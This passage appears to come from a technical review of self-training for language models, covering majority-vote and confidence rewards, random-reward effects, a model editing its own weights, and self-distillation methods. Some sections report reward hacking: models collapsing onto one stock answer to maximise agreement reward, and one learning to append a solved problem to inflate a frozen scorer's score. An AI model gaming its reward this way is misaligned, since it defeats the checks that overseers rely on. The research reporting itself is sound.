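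Qi and colleagues also tried a second stage of training with the 4-billion-parameter model, on puzzles with four or five people. The model reached 44.8% using its own verdicts in both stages, compared with 53.3% using the answer key in both. It also reached 53.3% using its own verdicts on the easy puzzles and the key on the harder ones. With the key on the easy puzzles and its own verdicts on the harder ones, the best result was 48.0%. These results suggest that outside help is most useful on the problems a model judges badly. They don't refute Sun, Liang and colleagues' earlier finding that a limited amount of outside help is about equally useful at any stage, because the key covered different puzzles in the two cases.

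Training on its own verdicts improved the model's pass@1 but left its pass@32 largely unchanged, as expected from sharpening. On puzzles with six to eight people, the two stages of self-judged training raised its accuracy from 10.3% to 20.6%. This gain need not reflect a new ability, because the model could already solve some of these puzzles before the training.

The gains were much smaller on ordinary mathematics. After training on its own verdicts about 20,000 more open-ended problems, the same model rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on a set of MATH problems and fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on GSM8K. Long arguments may be harder for a model to judge than solutions to puzzles, but the training problems had no answer key, so Qi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the gains were limited by bad judging or by a poor match between the training problems and the tests.

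### A model that edited its own weights

A model can also use its judgement to decide how its weights should change. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model writes its own fine-tuning data and can choose the training settings. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model according to how well it performs after this fine-tuning.

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, left out the fine-tuning. They gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its own weights, its graded answers to math practice problems, and a program that let it write new values into the weights but not train them. It could also run itself up to 20 times per session to compare the edited and unedited versions or to read its internal states. Before the model submitted an edit, the researchers' software tested it on practice problems that the model couldn't see.

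In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew or abandoned the other five. Two of the three clearly improved its results on 490 unseen problems. The more successful one, from session 8, added 0.5 to a setting in 48 of the model's layers. According to the model, this makes the influence of earlier text fade faster in those layers, so long reasoning gets stuck less often.

The reference answers to the practice problems came from outside, so this wasn't a test of the model's judgement alone. But the model's diagnosis suggests where the improvement came from. In an earlier session with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, it wrote that 80.5% of its answers had run out of tokens but 96% of the finished ones were right, and concluded, "my reasoning is sound but I'm too verbose". The two successful edits addressed the same problem. The last column below is the share of right answers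 divided by the share of finished ones, at the 16,384-token limit used for the final test.

| Version | Ran out of tokens | Right, of all answers | Right, of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.6% | 57.2% | 86.1% |
| Edit from session 2 | 28.8% | 61.3% | 86.1% |
| Edit from session 8 | 26.1% | 63.8% | 86.3% |

The model finished more answers than before, and the finished answers were almost exactly as accurate. The gain of 6.6 points therefore looks like better use of an ability the model already had. In some cases, the original model had found the right result early and then repeated that it was about to write its answer until it ran out of tokens.

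A second experiment also recovered an existing ability. Fan and colleagues took a copy of the model and replaced eight rows of one weight matrix with noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. The original model found the damaged matrix and limited its extreme values, and the copy's accuracy rose to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original.

Smaller models from the same family couldn't do any of this. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and the 4-billion-parameter model withdrew its edits after they reduced its accuracy to zero. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested its edits only on problems it already failed, so the tests couldn't detect a drop in accuracy.

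Editing may not have been the only way to get the 6.6 points. Only 5.6% of the original model's answers were stuck in a loop, while 33.6% ran out of tokens, so most of the unfinished answers were not repeating themselves. A higher token limit might have let many of them finish, though each answer would have taken more computation.

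## Self-training without correct answers

Reinforcement learning normally needs something outside the model to score its answers, such as an answer key or a set of tests. From 2025 on, researchers tried computing the reward from the model's own outputs instead. Researchers had already fine-tuned PaLM using its own majority votes, but only in a single round. Reinforcement learning updates the model hundreds of times, and this kind of reward changes as the model does.

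Most of these methods use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. If the answers have rewards r₁ to r_G, the algorithm gives answer i the value

A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive A more probable and answers with a negative A less probable. The methods differ in what they use as r.

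### Agreement as the reward

In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a model on test questions without their answers, rewarding agreement among its responses. The model writes 64 responses to each question, and the most common answer becomes the label. A response gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise, and the model trains on 32 of the 64.

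The table gives accuracy in percent before and after training. AIME and AMC are American school mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, without thinking | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
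| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The models surpassed their own original majority votes. On AMC, single responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended more than 20 points above its original majority vote. As a model improves, its votes improve too, so the later labels are better than the first ones. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did nearly as well without the correct answers as it did when trained on the same questions with them.

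Part of the gain probably comes from the model learning to finish its responses and state an answer, rather than from better mathematics. Zuo and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 36.3% of those at the middle level. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. Since it did worse on the easiest problems and wrote such long responses to them, it was probably failing to finish or to state an answer. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems in an average of 624 tokens. On the hardest level, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

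On AIME 2024, the vote was right for only 37% of the questions at the start, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer is 7, and in ten responses the model gives 3 three times, 7 once and six other wrong answers, all different. The vote picks 3, so those six answers get a reward of 0, as they would with an answer key, and most of the rewards are correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and offer it as a reason why training tolerates bad labels.

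The argument is incomplete. The mean reward in the example is 0.3, so the three responses that say 3 have a positive A, and the one right response has the same negative A as the scattered mistakes. On this question, training moves the model away from the right answer. The model can still improve overall if it learns more from questions where the vote is right. Otherwise the error reinforces itself. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes popular wrong answers whose share of the vote grows from round to round, and uses tools to check answers before they become labels. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how dominant the leading answer is and how often the label changes, since the reward is reliable only while the right answer holds the majority.

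### Confidence as the reward

A vote needs short answers to count. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewarded the model's confidence instead, which they could compute for any text. Their method, Intuitor, uses a measure called self-certainty:

self-certainty = average over all tokens of KL(U ‖ p)

Here p is the model's distribution over the next token, and U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The score is zero when p equals U. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the score is 0.43 for probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and 2.08 for probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01.

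A closely related reward is negative entropy. The entropy of a distribution is −Σ p log p, which is large when the model spreads probability over many tokens and zero when it puts all of it on one. The same two distributions have entropies of 0.94 and 0.17.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset with three different rewards. The last two columns show results on programming, which was not part of the training. In CRUXEval, the model must predict the output of a given program.

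| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Training with self-certainty gave slightly worse results in mathematics than training with the answer key, but clearly better results in programming. Zhao and colleagues attribute the programming result to longer reasoning, because the model began to work through a program in words before writing any code. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but mainly because it had answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense before the training.

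Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, used negative entropy. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five mathematics tests from 24.9% to 42.9%, compared with 43.9% for reinforcement learning with an answer key. The same method barely helped Llama-3.1-8B, whose average rose from 19.6% to 19.9%. Reinforcement learning with the answer key raised it to 25.6%, so the model could learn from the training problems. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama lacked the reasoning habits that make confidence a good guide to correctness.

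*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports gains from ten training steps on a single unlabelled question. A model can't learn much mathematics from one question without its answer, so the gains must come from abilities it already had.

### How the reward collapses

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same reward as TTRL, but trained on large sets of problems and tested on different ones. For a while, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved as fast as it did with an answer key, and its accuracy roughly doubled. On the hardest training set, DAPO (17,398 problems), accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. By then the model was answering every question with almost random text followed by the same final answer.

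The failure develops in stages:

1. At first, responses that agree with each other are more often right than those that don't. Rewarding agreement therefore also rewards correctness.
2. Nothing in the reward depends on the truth. If the model agrees with its own majority 60% of the time on hard problems, its average reward is 0.6. A model that answers every question with "1" has an average reward of 1, the highest possible.
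3. Solving more hard problems raises the reward slowly. Drifting towards a stock answer raises it quickly, and more so when the problems are hard.
4. A penalty for moving away from the original model should prevent this, but its weight was only 0.001. The reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped at the moment accuracy fell.
5. Once all the responses to a question agree, they have the same reward, and the algorithm has nothing to compare. No later update on that question favours a better answer.

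Test-time training on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 didn't collapse in this way. For nearly every question, the model ended up giving the same answer on every attempt, but that answer differed from question to question. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that with so few questions the model soon settles on its answers and stops changing, whereas training on thousands of fresh problems keeps pushing it towards one answer for everything.

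They tried three remedies, all of which helped. The first stops training when accuracy peaks on a small set of problems with known answers, for which 1% of DAPO was enough. The second trains only on the easiest third of the problems, which can be identified without an answer key by how strongly the model's votes agree. The third takes all the votes before training and never updates them. Updating the votes brought little benefit and made training less stable.

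Zhao and colleagues found the opposite for confidence scores. When the original model scored the responses throughout training, the student learned after about 100 steps to append an extra, already solved problem to its answer. This raised its score, and accuracy collapsed. When the current model did the scoring, training stayed stable. The two results are compatible because a label stored before training stays the same whatever the student writes, while a frozen scorer has to rate each new response and can score a new kind of response too highly. *Co-rewarding* (2025), which reports frequent collapses in self-rewarding methods, takes the reward from a different view of the question or from a model separate from the current one.

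### Random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) tested how much the reward matters by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, according to the summary in *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding answers that matched the majority vote raised it by 27.1, so the information in the votes added at most about six points over random rewards. Llama and OLMo2 improved little or got worse with random rewards.

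Random rewards should have no effect on average. If the reward doesn't depend on the response, the updates cancel in the same way as when a model trains on its own unchecked samples. *Checking the Checkers* lists three competing explanations for why they didn't:

- **Clipping.** GRPO stops pushing a token's probability once it has changed by a set fraction, say 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit of 1.08, so the rule only ever holds back its decreases. Common habits therefore grow stronger. Qwen2.5-Math has a habit of reasoning in Python code, and Shao and colleagues saw it rise from 65% of responses to over 90%.
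- **Memorised questions.** Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B only 3.8%. On a benchmark the model can't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.
- **Model strength.** On this view clipping is too weak to teach anything, and strong models of any family can gain.

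*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found the effect with training problems that probably do not appear in Qwen's training data, but Qwen may still have memorised the test questions.

More recent evidence weakens the idea that only Qwen models respond to random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts that contained a mathematics instruction and a string of random tokens in place of a question. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Because the training material contained no questions or answers, the models could have learned only how to respond to the instruction. Whether this helps depends more on the state of the particular model than on its family.

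Any study of label-free training therefore needs a comparison run with random rewards on the same model and questions. Only the gain beyond that run can be credited to agreement or confidence. The study also needs several kinds of model and a test released after them. Qwen2.5-Math's gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, which came out after the model.

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) included such a run in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*. The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five tests. RENT, their own method, rewards low entropy.

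| Reward | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.2 | |
| Random | 52.8 | 2.6 |
| Correct answer format only | 52.8 | 2.6 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 55.5 | 5.3 |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 55.9 | 5.7 |
| Low entropy (RENT) | 57.7 | 7.5 |

Random rewards and a reward for correct formatting produced equal gains, each nearly half the gain from the vote. The rest is a real but modest effect of the vote or of confidence. RENT's lead over TTRL comes entirely from AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions, and Prabhudesai and colleagues trained on those questions.

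### Problems the model invents

These methods still need a supply of questions. Shafayat and colleagues mention Absolute Zero, a system from the same month in which one model both invents programming problems and solves them. As the proposer, the model writes a short program and an input. As the solver, it has to predict the output, find an input that leads to a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples.

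A code executor, which runs programs, discards proposals that crash or give varying results and supplies the right answers. Absolute Zero therefore has no human questions or answer key, but it has a reliable verifier. Absolute Zero reports that the average score of a Qwen2.5 coding model with 7 billion parameters rose by 10.2 points across programming and mathematics. The gain was 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters and 13.2 with 14 billion.

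The proposer also needs a reward that trains it to write useful problems. If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the proposer's reward is 1 − s, but zero if the solver always or never succeeds. R-Zero, from August 2025, does not use the executor. It makes two copies of one model, a challenger that writes mathematics problems and a solver whose majority vote supplies the answers. If a share s of the solver's responses agree with the majority, the challenger's reward is 1 − 2|s − ½|, minus a penalty for repetitive problems.

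| Share s | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 87.5% | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero favours problems that the solver can barely solve. This is safe because the executor computes the correct answer. R-Zero favours problems that split the solver's answers evenly, and a badly worded problem can do that as well as a hard one.

Over three rounds of R-Zero, the average mathematics score of Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 49.2% to 54.7%. Meanwhile, the problems became harder, and the accuracy of the labels chosen by vote, judged against GPT-4o's answers, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. The system has no way to detect this decline. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that a rising internal reward can hide the fact that the problems have become too uniform or that the generator and verifier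 now make the same mistakes.

### Labels that predict one another

A majority vote treats each question separately. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, proposed a method that labels a whole set of examples together. Internal Coherence Maximization looks for the set of labels that makes each label easiest to predict from all the others. If each example has an input x_i and a label y_i, the method maximises

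α × Σ_i log p(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

where p is the model's own probability and α sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose the examples are solutions to arithmetic problems, each to be labelled right or wrong. A model that sees many correctly labelled solutions can work out what the labels mean and predict the next one. If the labels are random, it can't. The contradictions matter because labelling everything "right" would also be easy to predict. Two solutions to the same problem with different results can't both be right, so that labelling loses points.

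There are too many combinations of labels to try them all, so the search starts with a few random labels, then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely, and repairs contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck. Finally, the model trains on the resulting labels.

Llama models trained this way did about as well as models trained on correct labels at checking mathematical solutions and judging whether claims are true. They did better than models trained on crowd workers' labels at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses. Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model this way for an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. It scored 75.0% on a standard test of reward models, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels, and the resulting assistant won about 60% of comparisons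 with its human-supervised counterpart.

The method is most interesting for questions that people can't judge reliably, because human labels then contain mistakes that a model trained on them may learn to reproduce. Wen and colleagues approximated this situation with the task of telling from a blog post whether a man or a woman wrote it. People were right about 60% of the time. The model reached about 80% without any labels, the same as with correct labels. The researchers could measure this only because the correct answers were known, which isn't the case for questions that nobody can answer.

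Coherence doesn't guarantee truth, because other labellings can be just as coherent. For example, labels based on what most people believe would also predict one another, since models also represent that concept well. The method finds whichever concept is most prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing, since nothing in the model marks such poems as better. A company that wants its model to follow an unusual rule would still have to state it or provide examples. The method also has to fit many examples into the prompt at once, so it doesn't suit long texts.

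### The majority's solution as a teacher

A majority vote can provide a solution to learn from as well as a reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces U-OPSD, which has the model write eight solutions to a problem and skips the problem unless at least half agree. It puts the longest solution that agrees with the majority into the prompt of a frozen copy of the model. The model being trained then learns to match the frozen copy's probabilities at each token of a solution that disagreed.

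The table compares U-OPSD with methods that use real solutions or answers. It gives the average accuracy of two Qwen3 models on five mathematics tests, with and without a long "thinking" phase before the answer.

| Training | 4B, no thinking | 8B, no thinking | 4B, thinking | 8B, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 43.6 | 74.9 | 76.1 |
| Fine-tuning on solutions | 42.7 | 43.4 | 74.7 | 76.2 |
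| GRPO with the answer key | 45.9 | 45.4 | 76.4 | 76.9 |
| Self-distillation with the real solution in view | 46.3 | 52.0 | 76.2 | 78.0 |
| TTRL | 41.8 | 43.5 | 75.8 | 77.0 |
| U-OPSD | 49.5 | 54.3 | 77.1 | 78.0 |

TTRL did far worse here than in its original tests, at least without thinking. Li and colleagues trained for only 150 steps on problems that were not in the test, while Zuo and colleagues trained on the test questions themselves, going through them many times.

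U-OPSD matched or beat training with the real solutions, although 13.3% of its majority answers were wrong in a check on 64 problems. This does not show that a model's own solutions are better than correct ones, because U-OPSD also selected its problems, trained only on solutions that disagreed and allowed them to be four times as long. The differences are also small relative to the variation between runs. Another U-OPSD run with the 8B model, the same threshold and the same number of samples scored 57.1, and Li and colleagues have not yet repeated their runs to measure this variation. They also picked each method's best checkpoint by its score on the tests.

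The reasoning in the majority's solution was essential. When the copy saw only the final answer, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model.

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, suggest why wrong votes may do little harm. They gave a larger model's solutions to the teacher copy of Qwen3-4B, and the student gained 1.95 points on three competitions whether the solutions were right or wrong. Right and wrong solutions led to nearly the same targets for most tokens and differed mainly near the final answer. However, the wrong solutions were for problems that the larger model sometimes solved, so many were probably near misses. Most of the student's responses also ended before they reached an answer.

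In the same experiment, the student gained only 0.8 points with its own correct solutions in view, less than half of what it gained with the larger model's wrong ones.

Repeating the procedure adds little. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that, with a similar method, at most one more round helped before further rounds made the model worse. Gains also shrank when Qi and colleagues repeatedly trained Gemma 3 4B on its own verdicts about logic puzzles. The first round added 9.7 points, the second 2.6 and the third 0.8, even with the best setting chosen each time. Together, the three rounds improved the model less than a single round with an answer key.

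## Teaching with the solution or the feedback in view

U-OPSD's idea of a teacher with a solution in its prompt comes from three methods from January 2026, which use more reliable information than a majority vote. On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD) uses worked solutions (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, 2026). Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) uses error messages and successful attempts (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, 2026). Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT) uses demonstrations (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, 2026).

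In all three, the student writes an attempt at a question. A self-teacher, which is the same model with the extra information in its prompt, then computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in the attempt. Training moves the student's probabilities towards these. In most context distillation, by contrast, the better-informed model writes the text and uses the same prompt for many questions.

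### The loss

Song and Zheng write the three methods as one loss. In slightly simplified form, training minimises

L(θ) = E[ Σ_t D( q(· | x, c, y_<t), p_θ(· | x, y_<t) ) ]

Here x is the question, c is the extra information and y is an attempt sampled from the student p_θ. The part of the attempt before position t is y_<t, and q is the self-teacher. The dots stand for all possible next tokens. D measures the difference between two distributions, such as the forward or reverse KL divergence, and E is the average over questions and attempts.

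To use the model as the self-teacher, the training program puts c in the prompt, adds the student's finished attempt and runs the model over the whole text once. This is much faster than having the self-teacher generate a new answer, which would take a separate run for each token.

Since the teacher and student are the same model, training could reduce the loss by moving the student's probabilities towards the teacher's or the teacher's towards the student's. In the second case, the model would learn to ignore the extra information. Training therefore treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed and computes the gradient only through the student, a step known as a stop-gradient.

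Training also treats the attempt as fixed, although changing an early token would have changed the later ones. Hübotter et al. and Shenfeld et al. both tried more exact calculations that include this effect, and neither group found a measurable benefit.

The student writes the text because in use it will have to continue from its own mistakes, and a perfect solution contains none. Song and Zheng cite a 2011 result on learners that imitate an expert. If a learner trains only on the expert's examples and makes errors at a rate ε per step, its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by an amount proportional to εT² in the worst case, because each error leads it into less familiar situations. Correcting the learner in the situations it reaches can reduce this growth if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes.

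### One token

Hübotter and colleagues illustrate the method with a program. They ask Qwen3-8B for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and it writes "return list(range(1, n + 1))". The feedback is "Don't include n." In Python, "range(1, n + 1)" ends at n and "range(1, n)" ends at n − 1, so the program needs to change just after "range(1, n". Suppose the next-token probabilities at that point are as follows (the numbers are invented).

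| Next token | Student | Self-teacher | log(teacher / student) | Change in student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " +", which includes n | 0.7 | 0.1 | −1.95 | −0.60 |
| ")", which leaves n out | 0.2 | 0.8 | +1.39 | +0.49 |
| All others | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | +0.11 |

The reverse KL, from student to teacher, is

KL(p ‖ q) = 0.7 × 1.946 − 0.2 × 1.386 ≈ 1.08

The last column shows which way training on this loss moves the student's raw scores. The score for a token v changes in proportion to p(v) × [log(q(v) / p(v)) + KL(p ‖ q)]. At "return" and "list", the feedback hardly alters the probabilities, so training leaves the scores there almost unchanged.

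With GRPO, the model would learn much less from this attempt. The program fails a test that requires n to be absent, so its reward is 0, and GRPO assigns the same negative value to every token in it, including "return". The reward doesn't show where the mistake is or what should replace it, so the model can learn this only through comparisons of many attempts.

The feedback in this example adds a requirement that wasn't in the question, so the model could not have found it through more reasoning. The requirement came from whoever wrote the feedback, and the model worked out which token the feedback affected.

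With the forward KL, the changes in the table would be nearly the same: −0.6, +0.6 and 0. The two measures differ much more when the student rarely writes the right token. If it gave ")" a probability of 0.001 and " +" a probability of 0.899, the forward KL would raise the score of ")" by 0.80 and the reverse KL by less than 0.01. This may partly explain why the forward KL worked better for OPSD and SDFT.

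The next table compares the three methods. A moving average slowly moves the teacher's weights toward the student's. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages how far each of two distributions lies from their midpoint.

| | OPSD | SDPO | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra information | Worked solution | Error message, failed tests or successful attempt | Demonstration |
| Self-teacher's weights | Frozen at the start | Moving average | Moving average |
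| Divergence | Forward KL, with a cap | Reverse KL for code, Jensen–Shannon for other tasks | Forward KL |
| Main models | Qwen3, 1.7 to 8 billion parameters | Qwen3, 0.6 to 8 billion; Olmo 3, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 to 14 billion |
| Main baseline | GRPO and fine-tuning | GRPO | Fine-tuning |

### OPSD: the worked solution in view

Zhao, Xie and colleagues used up to 30,000 mathematics problems with solutions. The self-teacher's prompt contains the problem, its solution and an instruction for the model to solve the problem in its own way. The student sees only the problem and writes a single attempt, which the program cuts off after 1,024 tokens. Most attempts therefore have no final answer, but the method doesn't need one because it never checks whether the attempt is right. Zhao, Xie and colleagues contrast this with STaR, which has to write a complete explanation and discards it if the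 answer is wrong.

Much of the difference between teacher and student was stylistic. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the average KL divergence was 0.79 at words such as "wait" and "therefore", but only 0.06 at numbers, operators and mathematical terms. OPSD therefore caps how much any one vocabulary entry can add to the loss at each position. Without the cap, the smallest model's accuracy collapsed during training.

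The table gives average accuracy in percent on three competitions, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. The "separate peaks" row takes the best checkpoint for each competition, so no single model achieved that average. The row above it gives the best average of any single checkpoint, calculated from the published scores.

| | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.1 | 61.2 | 61.8 |
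| Fine-tuning on the solutions | 35.8 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
| GRPO, peak within 500 steps | 37.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| OPSD, final checkpoint (step 100) | 42.5 | 61.4 | 63.4 |
| OPSD, best single checkpoint | 42.5 | 62.8 | 64.3 |
| OPSD, separate peaks | 43.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 |

Zhao, Xie and colleagues write that OPSD matches or exceeds GRPO in every setting. This is clearly true of the smallest model. For the other two models, OPSD's final checkpoint scored slightly below GRPO's peak, and OPSD's best single checkpoint scored slightly above it. The paper doesn't give GRPO's final scores, so we can't compare the final checkpoints.

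OPSD's clearer advantage is that it generates fewer tokens. For each problem, GRPO generated eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens, or as many as 128,000 in total, while OPSD generated 1,024. But the training problems also suited OPSD. More than half of GRPO's batches soon had no variation in their rewards and so provided no training signal. The solutions were concise, and fine-tuning on them made the models reason more briefly and less accurately.

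On AIME 2025, the smallest model's score rose from 36.7% to 43.9% after 50 steps with the forward KL, then fell to 41.1% after 100. With the reverse KL, it reached 37.5% and then fell to 35.0%. Allowing attempts of 4,096 tokens did not consistently help, perhaps because the early tokens determine the approach and the later ones are easier to predict. Training for more than 100 steps could make performance collapse.

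### SDPO: errors and successful attempts in view

In SDPO's reinforcement-learning loop, the student writes several attempts at each question, and a program tests them. For a failed attempt, the self-teacher's prompt includes the error message or failed test, along with a successful attempt at the same question if there is one. A typical error message reports a division by zero, the line where it happened and the input that caused it.

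The main test used the same 131 LiveCodeBench v6 problems as Zhang and colleagues' experiment on unchecked code. Qwen3-8B, without thinking, solved 27.9% of them before training. After 80 steps of training, it solved 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts as GRPO. Repeated runs varied by less than a point, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

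However, both methods trained on the problems they were scored on. Half of each problem's tests were available during training, and all of them were used for scoring. The comparison between SDPO and GRPO is fair, but it doesn't show how well either model would do on new problems. Hübotter and colleagues also point out that SDPO beat Claude Sonnet 4's 40.5%, but Claude wasn't trained on these problems' tests as part of the experiment.

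They tested which information mattered most. The middle column gives the original model's accuracy with the information in its prompt, and the last column gives the student's accuracy without it, after up to 60 steps of training.

| In the self-teacher's prompt | Self-teacher before training | Trained student |
|---|---|---|
| Test output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| Successful attempt | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
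| Both, and the student's own attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Adding the test output to a successful attempt barely improved the self-teacher's own answers, but it raised the student's accuracy by almost six points. One likely reason is that test output is available even for problems the student has never solved. The self-teacher may still fail those problems, but it can lower the probability of the token that caused the error. Repeating the student's attempt in the prompt biased the teacher toward that attempt, and the student's answers became less varied.

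The student also ended well above the self-teacher's original accuracy. Letting the self-teacher improve with the student can help but isn't necessary, since a frozen self-teacher also produced a student with 48.8% accuracy. The original self-teacher's score reflects one round of feedback, whereas the student learns from new feedback on each attempt, so the effects can add up.

The choice of self-teacher mattered mainly in one respect. When the current student served as its own teacher, the best accuracy was only 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Shenfeld and colleagues had the same problem with SDFT, and explain that small random changes in the student also change the teacher, which can then reinforce them. A moving average slows this down by updating the teacher's weights φ according to

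φ ← (1 − α)φ + αθ

where θ stands for the student's weights. With α = 0.01 and one update per step, the original weights still make up 45% of the teacher after 80 steps. This may be why the moving average did only slightly better than the frozen teacher, at 49.3%. A third version mixed the probabilities of the current and original self-teachers and reached 50.6%. For SDFT, the frozen teacher was stable but consistently worse than the moving average.

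SDPO can also work without error messages, using only successful attempts as the extra information. Hübotter and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3 on four sets of science questions and a test of using software tools. The best scores within five hours of training averaged about 70% for SDPO and 67% for GRPO. On chemistry questions, Olmo 3 reached 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO, but in biology both models scored about three points lower with SDPO. SDPO also produced answers less than a third as long on average. In one example, the model trained with GRPO wrote "Wait" 25 times before choosing the wrong answer.

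### Learning from failure alone

SDPO lets a model learn from error messages, so the model can start improving on a problem before it has ever solved it. Hübotter and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B separately on individual programming problems. Nine of the problems were so hard that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving each one in 64 attempts.

SDPO found a solution to these nine problems within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of its runs. Sampling repeatedly from the original model succeeded in 41.5%, and a long conversation that kept adding feedback to the prompt succeeded in 35.6%. The conversation eventually filled the context window and its oldest feedback had to be dropped, whereas SDPO stores the effect of the feedback in the model's weights.

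On one problem, only SDPO succeeded, first finding a solution after 321 attempts. The original model, given feedback on one attempt in its prompt, had failed every time on that problem and on 14 others in a wider set of 19. The self-teacher could therefore guide the student towards solutions that the teacher itself couldn't write. SDPO needed about a thirteenth as many attempts as repeated sampling on two of the 19 problems, but about twice as many on another.

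### SDFT: learning a new task without losing old ones

SDFT is for tasks that have demonstrations but no automatic check. The self-teacher is given a demonstration for the question and asked to write its own response. On a software tool-use test, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right action 42% of the time without a demonstration and 100% of the time with one. Shenfeld and colleagues read 50 of these responses and found valid reasoning in all of them, so the model wasn't just copying the answer.

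SDFT is meant to teach a model new tasks without catastrophic forgetting, the loss of older abilities during further training. The table compares SDFT with ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. "Other abilities" is the average score on six general tests, which was 65.5% before training.

| New task | Before training | Fine-tuning | SDFT | Other abilities, fine-tuning | Other abilities, SDFT |
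|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
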